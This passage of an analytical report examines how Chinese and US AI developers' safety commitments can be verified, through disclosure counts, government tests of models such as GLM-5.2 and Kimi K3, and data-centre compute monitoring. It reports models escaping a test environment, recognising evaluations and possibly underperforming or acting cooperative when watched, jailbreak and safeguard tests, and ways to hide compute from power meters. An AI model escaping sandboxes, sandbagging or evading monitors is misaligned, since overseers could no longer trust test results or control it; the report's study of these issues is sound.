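SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, took a third approach in October 2026 by counting models instead of grading companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

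Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded each one's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a specific result on harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety.

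SemiAnalysis could match a result to 31 of the 857 releases (3.6%), and the result was available at or before launch for only nine of them. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813. Neither news account explains how it classed the remaining 13. Given its definition, these most likely came with some statement about safety that was too general to count as a result.

The 3.6% figure makes Chinese disclosure look worse than a count by company would. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a developer that releases a model in eight sizes and reports tests on one gets credit for one release in eight. Concordia AI counted companies instead and gave credit to five of the ten it examined, so both counts can be right. The SemiAnalysis count also goes back to 2021, more than three years before the Chinese industry commitments, so it includes many models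 released before their developers had made those commitments.

The firm also found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. These are the risks that matter most to other countries.

The size of the gap between China and the United States is unknown because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches, but under the same rules American companies would also score lower for every small variant and research model without results of its own. A fair comparison would require the same count of American releases, not just an impression that American companies usually publish, to set beside the 3.6%.

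### Tests that the public never sees

In all of these scorecards, a zero means that the researchers found nothing, though the company may still have done something. This is easy to forget when writing about a rival. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation did not mention safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* observed that the company did not appear to have tested the model before release. The article acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private, and that outsiders could not know, but it still called the silence "apparent negligence" and an argument for American chip controls.

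DeepSeek says in a general document about its models that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks. Arab 48 points out that such a description can't be tied to a result for any particular version. DeepSeek promised in December 2024 to test its models before release, but its published documents don't show whether it did so for V3.2.

Chinese companies also send some of their test results to regulators instead of the public. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers have to run many tests and submit the results, which takes many employee hours. Chinese models are therefore tested before release. But Sheehan added that the overwhelming majority of this work concerns political content and social issues. A company could therefore pass every test without checking whether its model helps people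 make biological weapons.

The public part of China's filing system for generative AI models is not detailed enough to fill the gap. Qian examined more than 6,000 of its records in *China's AI Landscape*. Each record covers a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and later versions generally do not appear. The records also omit models that a company uses only internally.

State-affiliated testers hold more evidence than they release. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank behind the Chinese commitments, published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But most of the results the academy has reported are anonymous, so a foreign reader usually can't tell which company a bad result belongs to.

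Disclosures can also make a company look better than its conduct does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume that official reports are truthful. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They gave Meta credit for protecting children because it partners with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had published thresholds, but they found no procedure connecting those thresholds to release decisions.

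Scorecards can penalise honesty. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external testing relates to internal use. It said the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute recommended that it assess risks earlier. Companies that had said nothing on the point got no such recommendation.

### How the scorers defend their method

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to report publicly. But they consider it fair to score public evidence, because the companies made their promises in public and have spoken in favour of transparency. Because the scores rely on the companies' own documents, a company can also raise its score by publishing more. Wang and colleagues accept that fully disclosing security measures for model weights might help someone steal them. But at least one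 company met each of the three indicators for weight security, which suggests to them that the others could reveal more without harm.

The Future of Life Institute replies that it chose indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies, and that its survey lets companies fill the gaps. SemiAnalysis says its count measures what an outside reader can verify. It warns against using the count to rank companies by safety, because companies name their versions and sizes differently.

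These are good reasons to score disclosure, but a disclosure score doesn't measure conduct, which is what the title of Wang and colleagues' paper is about. How much a company's silence should count against it depends on what an honest company in its position would have published, which a later section discusses.

### When graders disagree about quality

Ratings of the same documents depend heavily on what the grader is looking for. METR found that most of the published frameworks contain capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks for quality, and the median was about 18%. By its scoring, a company that adopted the best practice of every one of its peers would still reach only 54%. One criticism behind the low scores is that the commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

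The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C came from seven people who agreed or from a split panel. Small differences in its scores therefore mean very little. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is noise, and the institute's report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The gap between Anthropic and DeepSeek is large enough that it would remain under most weightings.

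Changes in scores over time are informative if the method stays the same. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators and most of the panel from the previous edition. Even then, when a score drops, as with xAI, the first thing to check is whether the company has stopped answering questions.

### What the documents can establish about Zhipu

Zhipu is the best test of how much public documents help in judging a rival state's developer, because it is a Chinese company that signed the commitments at Seoul and appears in both the institute's index and the SemiAnalysis count. It clearly fails the first of the five claims, and also fails the second because it has published no thresholds.

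The published documents contain little about Zhipu's testing. The institute's panel gave the company an F for risk assessment, but that grade reflects how little evidence the reviewers had, and Zhipu may have test results that it has shown only to regulators. The documents also don't show whether it has ever held back a dangerous model. Still, it would be false to say that Zhipu did nothing after signing. It answered the institute's survey, which four of the nine companies did not, and the institute credits it with some capacity to respond to incidents and some precautions for models in internal use.

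Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not done so sixteen months later. The same is true of Mistral in France. Inflection AI, an American signatory, had no framework in December 2025. To be consistent, an American official who cites Zhipu's failure would have to cite Mistral's too, and check whether Inflection has published a framework since.

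## What outside tests of released models show

Zhipu has published no safety framework, but outsiders can test its published models without the company's help. The results can fill some of the gaps in company documents because they don't depend on what a developer chooses to disclose.

How much a tester can do depends on how the developer released the model. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch a tester's requests, block the account or change the model between tests. Testers can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs closed. American testers can therefore examine China's leading models more freely than Chinese testers can examine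 America's.

### One test from start to finish

Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing centre, finished assessing it 22 days later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in detail.

CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Zhipu's recommended settings. It chose a compressed version because Zhipu seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check that this set-up wasn't lowering the model's performance, CAISI first reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores.

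The tests of hacking ability included ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and its score is the share of possible milestones it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Among the American comparison models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%.

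CAISI combined results from many such benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual scores, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models for its overall scale. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

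For the safeguard tests, CAISI left the American models' public protections switched on. It sent GLM-5.2 a private set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public ones, and the model refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which are not openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often than the American ones. For the biology questions, CAISI checked only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

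These results bear most obviously on Zhipu's Seoul promise not to release a model whose risk stays above a threshold. But Zhipu had not kept its easier promise to publish the threshold, so it was almost impossible to check whether a release broke the harder one. Zhipu could also argue that a model six months behind the leaders is not a frontier model under the Seoul definition.

The results are more directly relevant to the Chinese industry commitments to disclose models' limits and take appropriate precautions with open-source releases. Zhipu published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no benchmark results on hacking or safeguards. A model that helps build attacks without refusing suggests that the precautions were weak, although "appropriate" is vague enough that Zhipu could disagree.

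### Where the American and British results agree

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. One of the simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI had tested V4 Pro on a wider range of subjects in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

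| Tester | Chinese model | Ability tested | Closest American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

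Both agencies measured roughly the same thing for GLM-5.2 and found that it hacks about as well as Opus 4.6. The two figures for V4 Pro don't conflict either, because CAISI's figure also covers mathematics, science, software and abstract reasoning.

In July 2026 the agencies jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only a few hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so UK AISI / CAISI (2026) treats the result as more uncertain. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected systems but not to well-defended ones. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the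 tests.

On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points is a poor basis for ranking developers.

The safeguard results are harder to reconcile. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, however, had found that the model refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests it was given. The most likely explanation is that the two testers worded their requests differently, so a verifier can't test the claim that "the model refuses dangerous requests" without specifying which requests.

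### Tests by Chinese institutions

For its July 2025 ratings, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested nine models from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, apparently for the safety of the code they write. It rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI. In another test, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which they classed as a content security risk.

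These ratings can't be converted into CAISI's scores, because CAICT used its own scale on an older generation of models. But CAICT has little reason to make Chinese models look dangerous, so its high-risk ratings support the American finding that some of these companies' safeguards are weak. Its good ratings deserve more caution, because CAICT invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round, and a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

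Concordia AI's count of Chinese companies' safety results, mentioned earlier, covers what the companies disclosed and does not test their models. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on AI's risks but frame and prioritise them differently, which may explain why testers in the two countries measure different things.

Chinese government tests of American models are much harder to find. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure, but he was not reporting a test result. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested both countries' models side by side. GPT-5.2 had the highest average safe rate on standard safety benchmarks, at 91.59%, followed by Google's Gemini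 3 Pro at 88.06%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a test of social bias. According to the paper, most of the models did well at refusing openly harmful instructions. GLM-5.2 did similarly well in CAISI's tests. A safety average that includes social bias is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

### What a result says about the developer

An outside test is most convincing when it finds a problem. After CAISI's test, Zhipu cannot credibly claim that GLM-5.2 refuses to help build attacks. A test can also expose exaggerated claims about a model's ability. Zhipu rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software benchmark.

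Finding no danger is weaker evidence than finding one, because a better tester might have found it. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

Even a clear test result doesn't show what the developer did before release. In August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anyone who downloads the final weights can measure how strong those safeguards are, but not whether Zhipu spent the two weeks improving them. Similarly, GLM-5.2's weak safeguards could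 mean that Zhipu broke the promise to test the model, rather than that it tested the model and accepted the risk. GLM-5.2's weights also reveal nothing about the models Zhipu runs internally, which fall under data-centre monitoring.

A model's bad behaviour doesn't prove that its developer acted in bad faith. In August an American security firm reported that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment designed by AISI, but models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been involved in similar incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The developer's response can be more informative. When outside researchers later obtained dangerous information from Kimi models, Moonshot began a review, Mint reported. Whether it then fixes the problem will be better evidence of its intentions than the original failure.

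### Models that recognise a test

All of this depends on a model behaving in a test as it would in ordinary use. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that detects a test may deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) measures how common it has become for models to suspect they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

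A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and the figure was 43%. As the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complained in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

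A verifier should therefore trust bad results more than good ones. If a model helps with an attack even though it suspects a test, the finding is still valid, but if it refuses, it may not refuse in real use. Both figures come from an American model, but Cheema links rising test awareness to general ability, so Chinese models will probably show more of it as they improve. Open weights help somewhat, because outsiders can examine the internal activity of a Chinese open-weight model, which is how Anthropic got its 43%. They can't do this with a closed American model.

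### Safeguards that users can remove

A closed model's developer can monitor use, filter requests and ban users. These protections don't apply when people download a model's weights and run it themselves. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that users can often undo that training easily. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, so the model is at least as easy to misuse as the results show.

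A verifier judging the Seoul promise should therefore treat closed and open-weight models differently. For a closed model, the verifier should check whether the safeguards keep the risk below the threshold. For an open-weight model, the verifier should assume that a determined user will remove the safeguards, and should compare the model's raw abilities with the threshold. A highly dangerous open-weight model would be unsafe to release even if it had a perfect refusal score. The developer can't recall copies after release, so a test that takes 22 days could show that the release was a mistake only after it was too late to undo.

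Comparisons between countries need similar care. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their system-level safeguards switched off, so those scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get. It also tested Zhipu's downloadable model rather than the company's own online service, where Zhipu may filter requests. The findings therefore don't support accusing Zhipu of running an unprotected service.

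### Testers who work for a rival government

CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, and The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's report on V4 Pro described a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. An earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek covered security flaws together with censorship, cost and the spread of Chinese models. Some of these topics matter to American industrial policy but have no bearing on whether DeepSeek kept a safety promise.

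In a joint report in November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That may be true, but an official who distrusts Chinese models for that reason could dismiss any good result they get.

CAISI doesn't appear to have tried to make GLM-5.2 look bad. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Zhipu, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant than other open-weight models to attacks that hijack an AI agent through the emails or documents it reads. AISI's matching result on hacking is further reassurance, but AISI isn't a neutral party, because Britain is an American ally and CAISI ran its tests with AISI's software.

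Chinese scientists can check part of this work by running ExploitBench on the same weights. They can't check the private benchmarks, which CAISI has good reason to keep secret because developers can train their models on public questions. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on a public software benchmark and by 36 on CAISI's private one. Training on public questions might explain part of the difference between those gaps, or the private test might be harder. If scientists from both countries chose the tests together, as Dong proposes, they could share the questions with each other and still keep them from developers.

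## Monitoring the data centres where models are trained

Outsiders can't test a model that its developer never releases. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and it is hard to hide that many chips or the power supply they need. A verifier who knew what the chips were doing could check whether a company has stopped developing a model it can't make safe, as the Seoul signatories promised to do.

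### Why verifiers would start with the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American think tank RAND, explains why compute is easier to account for than anything else a developer needs. Developers need AI chips in huge numbers, and the chips have fewer uses outside AI than electricity does. A verifier tracking all electricity use would have to investigate sites unrelated to AI, such as steelworks. Algorithms and data take up very little space, so a developer can store them almost anywhere.

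War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power sources are also visible from outside. Working out what a data centre is doing is much harder than finding it, and most of the technical work is on that harder problem.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. This keeps inspectors away from small firms and home computers, but they could miss a finished model being run for a few dangerous tasks, which takes far fewer chips than training it. A fixed threshold will also become less effective as chips and algorithms improve, because each year a developer can train an equally capable model with less computing. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit will work forever, and see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems for long enough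 that other countries can prepare defences.

### Four checks

The process would begin with declarations. Developers and cloud companies would report, in confidence, which large clusters of chips they own and what they used them for. Suppose a Chinese developer declares that a cluster of 20,000 chips spent the summer training one model, and that the model gave no useful help with biological weapons in an agreed test. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier check four things:

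1. The cluster really did train that model, using the declared code and data.
2. The model has the properties that the agreement requires, such as a safe result on the biology test.
3. The cluster did no other large-scale work that summer.
4. The developer has no other large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four are true, all of the developer's large-scale computing complied with the agreement. But a developer that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. For example, perfect records from the declared cluster are of little use if the developer has a second cluster that nobody has found.

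The first two checks involve the model's weights, training data and code, which are the developer's most valuable secrets, so each tool has to let the verifier carry out the check without revealing them. Baker and colleagues describe six sets of tools, which they call layers. Three are technical, based on chips, network cables and physical sensors, and the other three, which the next section covers, depend on people. In principle, any one layer could handle all four checks by itself.

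### Security features inside the chips

Some of the necessary hardware already exists. Secure boot, for example, makes a chip start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues propose that this software should sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. The chip would also count its certificates, so a developer couldn't delete one without being detected.

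A second feature, confidential computing, would keep each side's secrets from the other. The developer supplies its model weights and the verifier supplies its test questions, both encrypted. The chip runs a program that both sides have read in advance, and releases only the result. Britain's AISI has already piloted confidential safety tests like this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

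The difficulty is trusting the chip. An American verifier would have little reason to believe a certificate from a Huawei chip, and Chinese officials might suspect that an American chip had a back door. The security record is also poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. By Intel's count, researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products of this type in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

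Baker and colleagues also consider chips that won't run work that breaks the rules. These would help with undeclared clusters, because a hidden chip would be useless without approval. But whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's data centres, so they suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

### Taps on the network cables

A verifier who doesn't trust the chips can instead monitor the cables with network taps, devices that copy the data passing through. Taps close to the chips would record the most, but they are the hardest to install, because the links between Nvidia's chips are proprietary and carry data at around a terabyte per second. Taps between servers are easier to install but record less. In either place, a tap that kept everything would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it would have to keep a random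 sample or process the data as it arrived.

The verifier then compares the developer's declaration with what the chips did, partly by re-running some of the work. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result roughly matches the later one. This would take place in a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would provide and operate the machines so that the developer can't rig them. To prevent the verifier from removing the model, the developer would supervise the work and control what information leaves the cluster.

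*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that would reveal even less. A gateway on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data going in or out. The verifier receives the hashes while the developer keeps the data. Later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the developer to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the developer has altered the data, it won't match the hash. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the developer can confirm that only hashes are leaving.

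The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching the developer, however much data the site handles.

Cankaya and colleagues build on two earlier reports. Harack and colleagues (2025), at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a "digital perimeter" that would record a cluster's traffic in a similar way. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined whether external networking equipment could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Chips usually need to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one, so a well-chosen limit could prevent training while still allowing models to run.

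All of these designs have weaknesses. The same training code can produce slightly different results each time, so the verifier has to decide how close a match to accept. A developer could also invent records of a training run that never happened. One defence is to make the developer use its training data in a verifiably random order, but that doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Encryption between chips protects a developer from thieves but makes the taps useless unless the developer shares the keys. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to prove from tapped traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

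The gateway has a narrower purpose than a full set of taps. It wouldn't prevent a secret training run inside the data centre, but it would make it hard to send the resulting model out through the cables without leaving a record. Someone would also have to physically monitor the building, because a developer could otherwise add a cable that bypasses the gateway.

### How much computation a power meter can miss

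Power meters are simpler than taps, and a verifier could fit them to existing data centres. The verifier would compare the reading with an estimate of how much electricity the declared work should have used. A reading for a whole building reveals little about the model inside, but sensors next to the chips could reveal more, since researchers have worked out a model's design from the magnetic signals around a chip. Baker and colleagues would therefore have secured computers analyse the readings.

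The method works only if electricity use is a good guide to computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how good a guide it is on Nvidia's A100 chips. The energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and even with the numbers involved. The highest figure measured was about 25 times the lowest, and energy use varied by a factor of two even within a single number format.

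One power reading can therefore fit many different amounts of computation. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest hidden computation that the reading can't rule out, divided by the most computation of the declared type that the machine could have done in the same period. A β of 0 means the reading rules out any hidden computation, while a β of 1 means the machine could have done a full load of hidden work without the meter detecting it.

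Two things limit the hidden work. Its energy use has to fit within the uncertainty about the declared work, and the work has to fit into the time the machine has left. If the declared work takes up a share *h* of the machine's capacity, then

β(*h*) = min[*s* × *h* + *b*, *γ* × (1 − *h*)]

Here *s* measures the uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses, and *b* the uncertainty about how much power the chip uses for everything other than computing. Both are relative to the energy used by the least energy-intensive hidden operation. The last term, *γ*, is how many times faster the chip can perform hidden operations than declared ones.

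In the A100 measurements, *s* was about 2.14, *b* was about 0.26 and *γ* was 2. More declared work gives more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it. The worst case for the verifier is when declared work takes up 42% of the machine, where the limits set by cover and time both equal 1.16. This value can exceed 1 because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.

The figure of 1.16 is a ceiling, because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheater at once. In runs on a chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity from the energy check. The true worst case for this chip is therefore probably between 0.41 and 1.16, so a power meter is a weak check on its own.

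The ceiling falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Highest possible β |
|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two real AI workloads | 0.071 |
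| The chip was warm and loaded with data throughout | 0.059 |

No verifier can meet the second condition today, because nobody has a trustworthy way to observe how fast another party's chip is running. Without knowing that speed, a verifier who re-runs the declared work still leaves β at about 1. The third condition is an assumption about what a cheater would want to compute, which the verifier can't observe. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and they expect an outside meter to be less precise.

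Even a hidden share of 0.059 may be too much for some agreements. The calculation covers one chip, not a whole site, but if the figure did carry over, a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,900. Over several months, that would count as large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition.

### Recognising training by its rhythm

The same three researchers, Kimpson, Baker and Graham, got a more encouraging result on a different question in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). A site has declared that it only does inference, which means running finished models for users, and a verifier wants to find out whether it is secretly training a model.

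When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate and then pause to share their results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests arrive and finish at different times. The training rhythm can drift, so Kimpson and colleagues track it with a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

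In tests on simulated power readings, the technique detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them. A simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the training, and only one gave the operator much protection. The strongest version of that method went undetected in 73% of five-minute periods. But frontier training takes weeks or months, so the verifier gets many chances to detect it. After a day, the test had caught 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. More time would catch few of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 simulated runs the evidence wasn't building up at all.

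In a small experiment, the operator needed 93% more compute to train a model to the same standard while hiding this way. That would be a heavy burden for a developer with a limited supply of chips, but the experiment used a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Kimpson and colleagues say it is an open question whether the increase would be the same at full scale, and someone may find a method they didn't test that needs less compute.

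The simulation is the main reason for caution. Its model of the power used in training comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with a real facility. The test also responds to any steady rhythm of the right speed, including some legitimate batch processing. An alarm would justify asking the operator for an explanation, but it wouldn't prove a violation. A later section covers the consequences of a mistake.

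### Why both results can be true

One of these papers concludes that power readings constrain hidden computation only weakly, and the other that they make hidden training detectable and expensive. These findings are compatible because the β calculation uses the total energy over a period to estimate how much computation took place, while the rhythm test uses the timing of rises and falls in power to identify what kind of computation it was. Similarly, you can't tell from a monthly electricity bill how many times your neighbours used their washing machine, but you might be able to tell from readings taken every few seconds that it is running now.

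The rhythm test is therefore most useful at sites where the operator has promised not to train at all. At a site that has declared some training, the verifier already expects a rhythm and needs to know whether the operator trained more than it declared. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that power readings are weak evidence about quantity.

This gives negotiators a good reason to ask developers to keep training and inference at separate sites. The verifier could then monitor the inference sites with cheap power meters and reserve its taps and re-running for the training sites. Checking that a site only does inference is much easier than checking that a company used no more than the agreed amount of compute.

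### Data centres that nobody has declared

The verifier can't use meters and taps in a building it doesn't know about. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips already in use are a problem because the verifier would have to trace them retrospectively. Satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits can point to suspicious sites, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a determined state could evade each one.

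American export controls show how hard chips are to track. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's records and sent agents to inspect sites alongside the Singaporean police. The case was still open in November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). An international verifier would probably have less access than those investigators.

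Chinese developers rent some of their compute from data centres in South-East Asia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. An agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would miss this rented compute.

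New American rules may help fill this gap. Since November, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies have had to identify their end users. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. These measures are meant to keep chips away from China, but they would also produce the kind of records a verifier needs.

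Export controls also give Chinese companies a reason unrelated to safety for hiding chips. A developer that trained a harmless model on smuggled chips would leave them out of its declaration, since declaring them would reveal the smuggling. A verifier who finds an undeclared cluster in China therefore shouldn't assume that the cluster was used to train a dangerous model. Negotiators could reduce this problem by agreeing not to use declarations to enforce export controls, although many members of Congress would probably object.

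The verifier would also have to work out whether the government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, since a government is likely to notice a violation before a foreign verifier does. If the Chinese government reported an undeclared cluster, the company would be the likely culprit. If the government said nothing about a large site it must have known about, it would share the blame.

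### How ready the tools are

No government could install a complete version of this system today. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect developers to be able to get around the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress. The Oxford report estimates that the tools will take a few years to prepare.

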